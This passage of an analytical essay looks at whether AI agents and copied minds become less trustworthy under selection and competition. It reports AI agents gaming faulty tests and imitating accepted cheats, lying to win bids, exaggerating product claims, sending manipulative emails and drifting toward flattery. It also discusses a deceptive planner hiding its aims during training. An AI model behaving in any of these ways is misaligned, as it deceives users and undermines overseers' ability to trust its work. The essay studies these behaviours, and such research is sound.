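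When these agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' code. Of those that saw a teammate cheat and the system accept the result, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The choice of model mattered as much as what the agents saw. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted.

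Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copies in the same neighbourhood became more alike, while differences between neighbourhoods grew. If ems influenced each other in this way, the 100 copies in the worked example would not drift independently. An owner choosing among them might find that copies differ much more between teams than within a team.

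Selection can act on such differences only if they survive copying. Vaid tested how long the cheating habit lasted by giving agents a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

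A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so a new copy starts without that experience unless the owner copies the conversation too. An em's file contains her memories, so copying her is more like continuing the conversation, and a habit of cheating would probably be copied too. In a further experiment, the record presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 agents cheated again. A copied em would similarly remember what her original had done. These experiments gave each agent only one or two programming problems, so they cannot show whether such a habit would last for months.

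Vaid did not make extra copies of successful agents. A firm that copied only agents that passed every test would have picked only cheats, because one test was faulty and nobody could pass it honestly. That is a far stronger link between apparent productivity and dishonesty than the −0.2 in the example.

Catching the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Warnings from honest teammates worked better, if they came early. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted the code, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one cheat, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. Once the record showed that the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A clan that wanted to stay honest would need members willing to object before a manager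 approved the work.

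## What has happened when AI agents were put under selection?

Researchers can already copy successful AI agents and delete the ones that fail, though nobody can run a labour market of ems. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, in which a charge for long answers ruined accuracy, is the closest experiment so far to Hanson's picture of copies competing for pay. Each run started with 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every round, all the agents got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and earned 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong.

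Each agent began with 1,000 units and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. To replace a bankrupt agent, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had the model rewrite that survivor's instructions "with variation", and gave the new version to the replacement.

One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, so an agent had to get 80% of its answers right to break even. The other market ignored mistakes but charged one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) of output, and an agent broke even at 100 tokens per answer. The starting agents got 37% of answers right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so on average they lost a little over 200 units a round in either market.

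| What the market did | Accuracy, round 1 to round 25 | Tokens per answer | Final agents descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fined wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 47% |
| Charged for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 93% |
| Replaced agents at random | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 32% |

The instructions that survived included lines like "Double-check your calculations" where mistakes cost money and "Silence is mandatory" where words cost money.

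### What selection did and what rewriting did

The last row of the table is a control to test whether rewriting instructions changes agents even when success makes no difference. In this version, the researchers used no money. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose by 29 percentage points. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or Claude may tend to make instructions more thorough whenever it rewrites them.

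In the Price equation, such a tendency counts as change within lineages, and the markets added selection between lineages. If rewriting alone would have brought accuracy to 67%, then from that level the fines raised it by 27 points and the charge for tokens lowered it by 57. The charge would then have lowered accuracy by about twice as much as the fall from 37% to 10% suggests.

Accuracy fell because the market bankrupted agents that wrote a lot, and these included most of the agents that could do the arithmetic. The model makes fewer mistakes when it writes out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and length was 0.82. It was 0.78 when agents were replaced at random, so selection had not created it.

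A correlation of 0.82 means one trait accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the other. In personality research, correlations between human traits and performance are rarely much higher than 0.2, so a workforce of copied people would probably change less drastically than these agents did.

The charge for tokens also reduced the number of founders with descendants at the end. In eight of the ten runs, every remaining agent descended from a single founder. Random replacement removed agents just as fast but left almost seven founders with descendants on average, so turnover alone does not explain the reduction. The surviving agents still differed from one another because each had rewritten instructions.

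A real customer would notice that nine in ten answers were wrong and go elsewhere, so the experiment is a better guide to work that nobody checks. It also covers only one model and one kind of task.

### When agents' choices affect one another

The agents in this market never dealt with each other, so none could gain by exploiting another. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an older experiment that used a game in which players decide how much to give to others. In each of ten generations, the better-scoring half of the agents survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after getting advice from the survivors. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, cooperation grew among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shrank among those using GPT-4o and showed no reliable trend among those using Gemini 1.5. The experiment had no control in which survivors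 were chosen at random, so part of the change may have come from how agents rewrote the strategies rather than from selection.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested larger groups and got less encouraging results. They asked three models to write strategies for three games, telling them to be either collective-minded or selfish. In the public goods game, the organisers double all contributions and share them equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. In the common resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, but harvesting too much can destroy it.

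A simulated population of 512 users then played these games for 2,000 generations. After each generation, every user compared results with one other user and might switch to that person's model and attitude. With earnings scaled from 0 to 1, the probability of switching was

1/(1 + exp(−(*their earnings* − *own earnings*))).

The preference for success was mild. A user switched half the time when the other had earned the same, and 73% of the time when the other had earned more by the largest possible margin. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

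| Game | Groups of 4: collective-minded users | Groups of 4: welfare | Groups of 64: collective-minded users | Groups of 64: welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selfish users took over in every game with groups of 64. The public goods game shows why group size matters. A player who contributes 1 unit gets back 2/*n* of it in a group of *n*, so a contributor loses half a unit in a group of four but almost the whole unit in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective-minded users, and such groups earn enough to attract imitators. If half the population is collective-minded, about one in 16 random groups of four will be entirely collective-minded, but practically no random groups of 64 will be.

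Clans could escape this problem if copies of one cooperative person worked only with one another, because their groups would be uniform at any size, like Muir's cages of related hens. But most em work would involve customers and rivals from other clans, so the result for large groups is more relevant to it.

The model also mattered. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's supposedly selfish strategies cooperated enough to do well, while groups using GPT's did almost as badly as possible. Yet in groups of 64, GPT's selfish strategies spread to 65% of users, compared with 16% for Gemini's. Users copied whoever was earning more at the time, even when this left everyone poorer.

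### Inherited personalities

In most of these experiments, agents inherit instructions or strategies, but *TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world where they inherit personalities. Twenty agents begin on a grid with scattered food. They can share energy, steal it, leave written notes and reproduce. Each has scores for honesty, dominance, the Big Five traits and eagerness to reproduce, which the model receives as a description of its character. A child inherits its parent's scores, each with a 50% chance of a random change.

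This comes close to a direct test of which personalities spread, but the researchers report how long populations last, what agents write and how they form groups, not which traits left the most descendants. Someone could work that out from the data they have released.

The results show that some motives can destroy a population. Agents urged to be creative wrote about ten notes each on average but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations died out after about 108 time steps. With milder encouragement, populations lasted about 1,670 steps on average. Agents with plenty of food were more aggressive than those in most of the conditions where food was scarce. Kindness was still much more common than conflict, perhaps because developers train models to be cooperative. If a model won't act on a low honesty score, selection can't reveal much about ruthless personalities.

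### Training a model by keeping what people like

Developers also use selection when they train a model, but they select among its answers. In one simple method, the model writes two answers, a reader picks the better one, and the developers train the model to write more like that. Any habit that makes an answer more likely to be picked can spread, whether or not anyone wanted it.

Flattery is an obvious candidate. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers flatter the user, and that a flattering answer beats a frank one with probability ½ + *a*. Both answers in a pair flatter with probability *p*², and exactly one does with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The share of flattering answers among the winners is therefore

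*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)(½ + *a*) = *p* + 2*ap*(1 − *p*).

The increase in each round is a slope, 2*a*, times a variance, *p*(1 − *p*), as in Gardner's version of the Price equation. If users prefer flattery only 55% of the time, and each new version of the model flatters as often as the previous winners did, flattery rises from 10% of answers to 10.9% in one round. It passes half of answers by the 23rd round, even if no user asks for flattery or notices that they like it.

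Pilgrim and colleagues cite evidence from Sharma and colleagues (2024) that training for human approval produces flattery at the expense of accuracy. They also mention that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. Training for one trait can thus change others correlated with it, as the market for short answers did.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) applied this kind of training to selling products, winning votes and attracting readers. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, and the researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. GPT-4o then checked for problems in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories. The table gives results for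 a fuller version of the training, in which the researchers also trained each model to predict the audience's comments.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
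| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The problems became more common in nine of ten cases, although the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Most of the changes are small in absolute terms. For example, Llama's misleading sales pitches rose from about 23 to 27. The headline figure of 189% more disinformation comes from Qwen's posts, where the number with false information rose from about 17 to 49.

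Llama's posts became more accurate and won more readers. The researchers repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Disinformation fell in four of eight comparisons, while populism and misleading sales pitches increased in all eight. So competition for approval doesn't always reward lies. In the formula, *a* is negative if false messages lose more often than they win, and the habit of sending them then fades.

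Real people shown pairs of product descriptions also preferred the trained Llama's version to the original, choosing it in 520 of 925 cases (56%). But they were judging how much they wanted the product, and had no reason to check the claims.

Training does more than filter answers. If a share *p* of answers show a habit, picking the winner from each pair can raise that share to at most 2*p* − *p*², which is less than double. Disinformation in Qwen's posts nearly tripled under the fuller version of the training. The model may have learned something broader from the audience's comments, such as that vivid details please readers, and then invented details of its own.

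Copying a firm's best salesman doesn't make him more or less honest, whereas training changes the model itself, so a model also learns when training selects among its answers. The closest equivalent for ems would be a clan whose members all study recordings of its most successful sales calls.

### Dishonesty without copying

Agents can also become less honest under competition even when nobody copies or replaces them. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts in 50 imaginary scenarios. Each bidder knew its own abilities, costs and timetable, but the client saw only what the bidders said. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. A model with access to all the facts counted the lies.

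Revising their instructions helped agents win. When GPT-5 had no guidance about honesty, it won 6% of its bids before the revisions and 48% afterwards, and the share of its turns that contained deception rose from 64% to 78%. That share rose by 12 to 20 percentage points in each of the six models tested.

Even before the agents revised their instructions, between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. Afterwards, 90% to 98% did. Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that other strategies can't displace once everybody uses it. Their experiment can't establish that, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no population of liars had to compete with honest newcomers.

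Agents told to revise their instructions towards honesty could also win, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid that way. But these agents still deceived in about 40% of their turns, and those using Gemini and Kimi K2 made more false claims per session than agents with no such guidance. Deceptive strategies also seemed to transfer better to nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen agents guided towards deception won every time, while the Qwen agent guided towards honesty won 67% of the time. Nine scenarios are too few to conclude much about honesty in general.

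Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, tested AI agents as sellers of real products. They took twenty online tools, ten advertised as providing data from Amazon and ten from Instagram, and first ran each one to find out which of 360 questions it could answer. Each tool then had a seller agent, which saw an example of the tool's real output and how often buyers had chosen each rival. The seller was told only to rewrite a short description of its tool so that buyers would choose it more often. Buyer agents had to choose from the descriptions alone.

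Sellers using each of the five models tested began to claim more than their tools could deliver, but by very different amounts. By the end, Amazon descriptions written by Gemini 3.8 Flash made an average of 4.7 claims that the seller's own evidence contradicted, compared with at most 0.8 for the other four models. The Gemini sellers also copied popular rivals' wording until the descriptions were nearly alike, and buyers mostly took whichever tool was listed first. Buyers' success on Amazon fell from 89% to about 30%, little better than the 28% expected from choosing at random. Tools that could answer almost nothing went from attracting no buyers to getting between a quarter and two fifths of the choices.

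With the other four models, buyers did about as well as before, and often slightly better, because longer feature lists helped them choose. But the best tool often lost customers. When the researchers added one sentence telling Gemini's sellers to claim only what their tools returned, the exaggeration became mild. A sentence saying that revenue depended entirely on being chosen made the exaggeration worse.

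All ten sellers in each market used the same model, and the researchers did not remove unpopular sellers or copy popular ones. The study therefore shows how each model responds to competition, but not whether sellers that exaggerate would drive out restrained ones.

Dishonesty also appears when agents run a business for a long time and keep meeting the same rivals. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. They classified 12.6% of the emails as false, manipulative, threatening or attempts to fix prices. More capable models were no worse than others. The odds of an agent sending such an email were 1.65 times as high after it had received one, and 1.58 times as high when it was short of stock. These are only associations, but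 they suggest that hardship and bad treatment could make workers less honest even if employers never select for dishonesty.

Changes like these belong to the second term of the Price equation, because the agents themselves change. If an employer then copied the agents that won the most contracts, selection would add to the changes from learning.

### How much do these agents resemble copied people?

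The agents in the arithmetic market all share one model and differ only in their instructions, so they are more like copies of one founder with different work habits than like a thousand different people. The experiment is good evidence that an employer can ruin something it never meant to change, but because there was in effect only one founder, it offers little evidence about which founders would win.

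We can learn more about founders by comparing models. The same request to attract buyers led one model to fill its descriptions with false claims and four others to exaggerate slightly, and in the games the word "selfish" led different models to behave quite differently. An employer choosing whom to copy would also need to find out how each person behaves under competition, since an interview might reveal little. But models differ because of how companies train them, so we can't use the differences among them to estimate how much honesty varies among people.

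Unlike the agents in the arithmetic market, ems would also know how they were being selected. The agents' ignorance let the researchers separate the effects of selection from those of strategy. An em accountant who knew that her firm copies whoever finishes fastest might skip checks on purpose, or warn a client that the firm's accounts are unreliable. Selection would then act on people who were already responding to it.

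A more direct test would put agents with different characters into one market, copy those that earned most, and measure how the survivors treat people who can't punish them. Researchers could run it now with ordinary models, and the inherited personalities in *TerraLingua* are a start. Running it with digital twins of particular people would require twins that behave as those people do when money is at stake. Today's twins do this badly, as Park and colleagues found using money games, so a market of them would mostly select among differences that the original people do not have.

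## Would the copies be less trustworthy than the people first copied?

Employers who copy people for profit choose them for their output, but a laboratory could start with character instead and copy someone whom others already trust. A faithful copy would do what she would do, and a decent person doesn't rob or kill people when she gets the chance. Much of the hope that imitations will be safe rests on this reasoning.

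### The argument for imitating a decent person

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the most careful recent defence. Cohen and Hutter consider a program that learns only to predict what a human would do next, and then does it. They argue that even a very advanced program of this kind would probably not seize control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A program that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of anybody, and its training pushes it towards good imitation.

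Critics reply that something inhuman could develop inside the program. In one version of this objection, which Cohen and Hutter adapt from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, the program comes to contain a planner with its own aims. The planner gives human answers during training to avoid being changed, then pursues those aims once people start using the program. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a program must also contain a part that works out what a human would do. During training, the planner only approves that part's answers, which doesn't require a planner. Each round of training adjusts the program to imitate better, so it should gradually remove the planner or repurpose it. Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the program.

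David Krueger, another AI researcher, worried that a program might learn "get this done" instead of "get this done as a human would", because the first idea is simpler, and then pursue it by inhuman means. Cohen and Hutter reply that no person in the training data ever took over the world to be sure of finishing a task, so the data would count against the simpler idea. In a comment on Cohen's post *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger had already answered a similar argument. He suggested that a program that learns in jumps might learn that people plan before it learns how cautiously they plan, and be dangerous in between.

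Neither worry applies to an em, because nobody trains it to resemble its founder. The scan copies her habits and limits along with everything else.

But the conclusion is weaker than it may sound. "Existentially safe" means only that the program won't wipe out humanity, so a perfect imitation of a swindler would qualify. No human has ever controlled everybody else, but that may be only because nobody has had the opportunity. It is weak evidence of what a person would do with such power, short of causing extinction.

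### Proposals that use many copies of a trusted person

Paul Christiano has made several proposals that rely on a trusted person's judgement. In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), he thought he had given the first precise AI goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

His later *Humans Consulting HCH* uses imitations directly. A woman puts questions to a machine that answers exactly as she would. The woman it imitates has such a machine too, and so on without end. If the woman and each imitation split their problems into ten questions, there are 1,000 imitations three levels down. Christiano called this his best precise model of a person's enlightened judgement, but also "pretty problematic". A guarded person keeps the system close to her own judgement but gets less work out of it. He did not know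 whether anyone could be both safe and capable.

Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* proposes a more practical plan. Researchers would put a computer in a house with a group of happy people who try to follow instructions. They would show these people pictures, videos and recordings, and log what they type. They would then train a program to type what the people would type, and freeze it. A great many fast copies of the program might then police the world well enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

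How well these plans can work depends partly on how accurate the imitation is. Earlier theory about learning in general environments described only how a learner would behave in the long run. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the first finite limits on the errors of a learner that can't reset its environment after a mistake. Such limits can help show that a copy is close to its original, but they have no bearing on who the original is.

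According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is also no reason to expect imitations to be more capable than the people they imitate. The paper suggests asking a model to predict people who don't exist yet, such as more capable future researchers. That might produce better answers, but it gives up the main attraction of imitation, which is that we can check the character of the person being imitated.

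### From one copy to a population

Cohen and Hutter contrast imitations with AI agents that developers train to be as competent as possible over the long term. They consider such agents dangerous and want regulators to restrict them. But an employer who runs 100 copies of a lawyer and keeps the most productive one is also selecting for competence, even if all 100 were perfect copies when they started.

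In the earlier example, ten rounds of keeping the best of 100 copies raised productivity by 2.5 standard deviations. Without selection, a single lineage drifting at the same rate would have less than a one in a hundred trillion chance of gaining that much in ten cycles, and about a 6% chance of losing at least half a standard deviation of trustworthiness. With selection and a correlation of −0.2 between productivity and trustworthiness, a loss of half a standard deviation is the expected result. The founder might have gone through any one of these changes herself, but she would almost never have become the person who results from all ten.

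AI developers face a similar problem when they improve an imitation by rewarding results. A common safeguard is to penalise the model for straying from a base model that only predicts text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this can fail even when the base model imitates a trustworthy person. In an unfamiliar situation, the base model has too little evidence of what the person would do, so it must assign some probability to things she would never do. The model being trained can then do those things to get reward, with only a small penalty.

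A population of copies can therefore turn out badly even though the argument about one copy is sound. The outcome depends on who volunteers, who gets copied most, how the copies change, what conditions they live in and which failings they share.

### Choosing the founders

Early scanning destroys the brain, so the first founders must be dead already or agree to die. In 1994 Hanson thought many of them might be cryonics patients, people whose bodies or heads a company froze after death in the hope of reviving them. He also advised would-be founders of large clans to ask whether they could value a hard and alien life, learn new skills quickly and get along with people like themselves. He did not mention honesty, and nobody knows whether people with these traits are more honest than others.

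Shulman recommended shaping the first ems "in benevolent directions, through careful selection, testing, and cultivation". If benevolent ems came first, they might build a world authority that kept later ems close to human values.

Selecting for character could more than make up for the half standard deviation of trustworthiness lost in ten rounds of selection for productivity. Suppose a test of character correlates at 0.3 with real trustworthiness, both follow bell curves, and a laboratory accepts only the top-scoring 1% of volunteers. The people it accepts would average about 0.8 standard deviations above the average volunteer in trustworthiness, or the 79th percentile. But about one in five of them would still be less trustworthy than the average volunteer, so the laboratory would do better to copy several of them than only one.

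Volunteers who wanted billions of copies would also have a strong reason to cheat on the test. A government might use the same methods to find founders loyal to it, who would be safe for the government and dangerous for its opponents. The most serious weakness is that careful selection constrains only the laboratory that does it. If a rival copies people for speed alone and undercuts that laboratory, most working ems will come from the rival.

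### Taxing or capping copies

Hanson argued in 1994 that politicians should tax uploads rather than ban them, and give the money to people who lose their wages. He noted in a footnote that if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

A flat tax would slow copying without changing who wins. With *w* again the wage, *r* the cost of hardware and *m* the least income she would accept for a copy, a tax of *t* on each copy changes the contract lawyer's condition to

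*w* − *r* − *t* ≥ *m*.

In her trade, most lawyers stop copying when the wage falls to $70,000, and the least demanding stop at $25,000. A tax of $20,000 a year would raise those thresholds to $90,000 and $45,000, so copies of the least demanding would still fill the trade. A tax would favour honest people only if it rose with the harm that copies did, and somebody would have to detect that harm.

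A cap on the total number of copies has the same defect, because employers would give the permitted places to whoever earned most. Capping each founder separately would do more. If ten billion ems worked and nobody could have more than a million copies, the economy would need 10,000 founders instead of the 1,000 that Hanson imagined. If the founders were the world's most productive people, and productivity correlated at −0.2 with trustworthiness, the founders' average trustworthiness would improve only from about 1.1 to 1.0 standard deviations below the human average. The main benefit would be that one founder's faults could affect at most a ten-thousandth of the workforce.

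Any cap would also need strong surveillance, which Hanson thinks would be hard to manage. He thought people might use cryptography to copy themselves in secret, even under a world government. Secret copying is the setting that most favours people who are good at evading the police, so a badly enforced cap could make the population less trustworthy.

He also argued against simply delaying uploads. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians hesitated, so the first uploads would have a bigger head start when they came, and the change would be more sudden. This argument applies to waiting with no plan, but not to a delay in which laboratories looked for better founders.

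Without limits, honest people might lose ground without dying out. Bostrom distinguishes being driven to extinction from becoming an ever smaller share of the population. Suppose a million honest lawyers keep their jobs while the number of other lawyers grows from one million to ten billion. The chance that a client who picks a lawyer at random gets an honest one falls from one in two to about one in 10,000.

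### Going back to a saved state

Deleting copies and restarting from a tested version limits drift, but the copies lose what they have learned and find it harder to keep promises. A lawyer who promised a client on Monday to keep a secret won't remember the promise on Tuesday if her employer restarts her from Sunday's file. Unless the employer tells her about it, she may break it in good faith. The client therefore relies on the employer to have a record of the promise and to show it to the lawyer.

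Resetting also doesn't undo changes the owner wants. Shulman expected competition to push firms into altering ems even if this might drive the ems mad or change their values. Suppose each of ten alterations raises output by 10% and has a 1% chance of damaging an em's values in a way that tests miss. Together they multiply output by about 2.6, with nearly a 10% chance of damage, which the saved state would then preserve. A firm that refused all ten would have workers less than half as productive as its rivals' and might go out of business.

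### The same character in a harder life

A copy can behave worse than her founder without any change in character. The founder may have a house, a spouse and savings, so she can afford to resign when her boss asks her to lie. Hanson's newly copied contract lawyer has none of these and owes money for her own hardware. *The Age of Em* predicts that ems would flatter their bosses more than people do today and criticise them less. Because they would be poor, they would also value honour, order and hierarchy more, and sharing less.

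Power and unfamiliar circumstances could undermine the copies' trustworthiness as much as poverty could. Commenting on *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, shared another reader's concern that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that if they aren't, imitations of them wouldn't be either. Most people's good conduct has been tested only in ordinary life. An em might wake to find that she runs a thousand times faster than the people she serves, or that her copies make up an army.

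Copying also gives rare lapses more chances to happen. Suppose a founder would betray a client in only one tempting situation out of 10,000. She could go through a whole career without doing it. If ten million copies each met one such situation a day, society would have to cope with about 1,000 betrayals a day, even though each copy was as trustworthy as she is. If poverty made each copy ten times as likely to give in, there would be 10,000.

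Staged tests would often miss a flaw this rare. The founder would get through 10,000 independent tests without a lapse about 37% of the time. Testers can run many more by starting a fresh copy for each test, but they can stage only situations they have thought of.

Treating copies well might do more to keep them trustworthy than testing them better. Cohen expects imitations to cooperate as long as their tasks are possible and they are fairly happy, because rebelling would then be against their interests. Hanson wanted uploads to live, work and trade with ordinary people. He wrote that short people could in principle kill all the tall people tonight, but some of their best friends are tall, and they would have to wonder who would be next. He thought it would be especially unwise to single uploads out for heavy taxes or treat them as property. But wages near subsistence leave little to spend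 on kindness that doesn't raise output.

### Faults that every copy shares

When copies share a weakness, somebody who finds it in one can use it against all of them. A thief who steals a mind's file can look for such a weakness in private. He starts a copy, tries to talk her into betraying her employer, deletes her when she refuses and tries something else on a fresh copy. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of working, he has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 30,000 attempts. He can then use the same words on every guard or accountant who runs from that file. The copies won't have heard them before, and their employer won't know that he has been practising.

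The safety of a clan therefore depends heavily on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that publishing the research and software openly would probably make the technology safer if the computers that run ems can be kept secure, but could make it more dangerous if computers are hopelessly insecure. They tentatively favour openness.

Employers could limit the damage by mixing clans, or by using copies of one person from different stages of her life. Mixing gives up some of the savings from training one mind and copying it. In his 1994 essay, Hanson mentioned holding every copy responsible for the crimes of any one, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost. The clan and its insurer would then both have a good reason to look for the clan's weaknesses, though no insurer could pay if all the copies failed on the same day.

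### A world authority over copying

A careful country or firm loses to a careless one, which undermines most of these measures. A single authority could deal with this problem, and Shulman and Bostrom both thought something like it might be needed. Shulman added that it would have to come before ems spread into space, where nobody could control them.

But the authority would need trustworthy ems before it could protect anyone from untrustworthy ones. Shulman thought rules on copying might be hard to enforce without em police, and the police would themselves be copies that someone had chosen. A mistake in choosing them would be much worse than a mistake by a firm, because a firm has competitors and a world authority doesn't. Using police from several unrelated clans, each able to raise the alarm, would reduce this risk and make it harder for one founder's copies to take over.

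### Why ems might behave better than people

Hanson expects several features of em life to improve behaviour. One is age, which he thinks would make most ems more agreeable, composed, conscientious and honest. Wright and colleagues found a rate of change of about 0.02 standard deviations a year. At that rate, twenty years of change in the right direction would add 0.4 standard deviations, nearly enough to cancel the 0.5 lost in ten rounds of selection.

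Selection works much faster than ageing, however. If each round of selection takes a few weeks of an em's life, ten rounds take less than a year. Ageing also helps only once, because an em gains little by getting older after she reaches the most productive age for her job, while selection can continue. Even an agreeable person may deceive a stranger to please her boss.

The suspicion of being in a simulated test, which Hanson also counts on, could restrain even dishonest ems. Let *k* be the number of staged opportunities for each real one, *G* an em's gain if she betrays someone in earnest, and *L* her loss if she does it in a test. If she can't tell them apart and cares only about money, she betrays when

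*G* > *kL*.

If failing a test would cost her $100,000 in future pay and there were 1,000 tests for each real opportunity, she would turn down anything up to $100 million. Simulating a fortune is no more expensive than simulating a wallet, so testers could stage the most dangerous temptations as often as they liked. The tests would still deter her least when the prize is control of a city or a country, which she may value more than any multiple of her pay.

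An em who behaves well, but would cheat if she knew nobody was testing her, is reliable but not fully trustworthy. This matters to the people who depend on her only if the tests stop or leave something out. Employers would pay for tests of loyalty to themselves. A firm that profits from misleading pensioners has no reason to check whether its salesmen are honest with them, and might even use such a test to find the best liars.

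Ems would also find it harder to get away with fraud. Hanson expects them to record their lives and reliably track who was copied from whom. If a lawyer claimed not to have known that a contract was false, a court could run a backup of her from that week and ask it. A police officer could send a copy of herself to read a company's private files, learn from the copy only whether the company had broken the law, and then delete the copy. Two ems who distrusted each other could each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer, let the copies share their secrets, and receive only a yes or no from it.

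These methods could greatly raise the chance of discovery. If a worker with only her own reputation to lose can gain $500 by cheating but would lose $1,000 of future business if caught, cheating stops being profitable once that chance reaches 50%. This protection depends on who controls the records and the backups. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems than among humans, partly because rulers could run faster than everybody else and put short-lived copies in positions of trust. He also noted in 1994 that uploads might have better control over their faces, so people would lose some of the unconscious signs they now use to spot liars.

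### Three ways to run a population of copies

How these forces balance depends on who pays for the copies.

| | One custodian | Open labour market | Copies that own themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on copying | The custodian | Employers and lenders | The copies |
| What makes a line grow | The custodian's approval | Output that a buyer can measure | Long-run return on its own money |
| Who can rely on the copies | The custodian | Employers, lenders and teammates | Lenders, regular customers and the clan |
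| Who is most exposed | The custodian's opponents | Customers who can't check the work, and outsiders | People with nothing to trade |

In the custodian setting, which Cohen and Christiano had in mind, a laboratory or government runs short-lived copies of someone chosen for her character, and no rival copy replaces her for being faster. The copies should then be about as trustworthy as she is, apart from the effects of strange circumstances and rare faults. The more serious worry is the custodian, who can test and reset her until she does what he wants. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, remarked that a "Big Brother" could keep people's goals fixed by restarting them from disk. If such a ruler had picked the version of a kind woman that never refused an order, his opponents would have good reason to fear even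 her copies.

The worry that selection will favour untrustworthy copies is strongest in an open labour market, where employers choose by visible results, copies change as they work, and deception is profitable wherever customers can't detect it. People can trust each other most when each can punish the other, as a worker and her employer can. A customer who buys an hour of advice from a stranger has much less protection, and people outside the deal, such as a family living next to a client's factory, may have none. Selection could favour untrustworthy copies even if productive people are generally no less honest than others. If productive people are more honest, and courts make firms pay for the harm they cause, copying could make even this population more trustworthy than the public.

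Copies that own property and pay for their own copying would fall somewhere in between. Such an em can refuse a dishonest job, and she and her clan lose a great deal if she ruins their reputation. In Hanson's account, selection favours the best long-term return, which should reward patience and keeping promises to people she expects to trade with again, but gives her no reason to be fair to people she will never trade with again.

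Many ordinary humans could be in that position. Hanson says their fate is harder to predict than that of ems, because they would be marginal to the em economy. He suggests they might be like today's retired people, who no longer earn wages but whom others rarely rob or kill, and expects ems to feel gratitude but not respect towards them. But retired people today are also the parents and neighbours of those who work, and most of them can vote. An em copied from another copy, living through centuries of her own time in a city of ems, might not know any humans.

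The custodian's setting, which avoids most of the selection, may also be the hardest to keep going. Wei Dai argued against Cohen that it could come too late, because a safe imitation has to capture a person's values accurately, while a dangerous AI needs to know little more than that people will resist it. Cohen replied that an AI would need a good model of human strategy to take over the world. Events since then favour Wei Dai on the timing, because AI systems already do skilled work while digital twins still miss most of what makes one person different from another.

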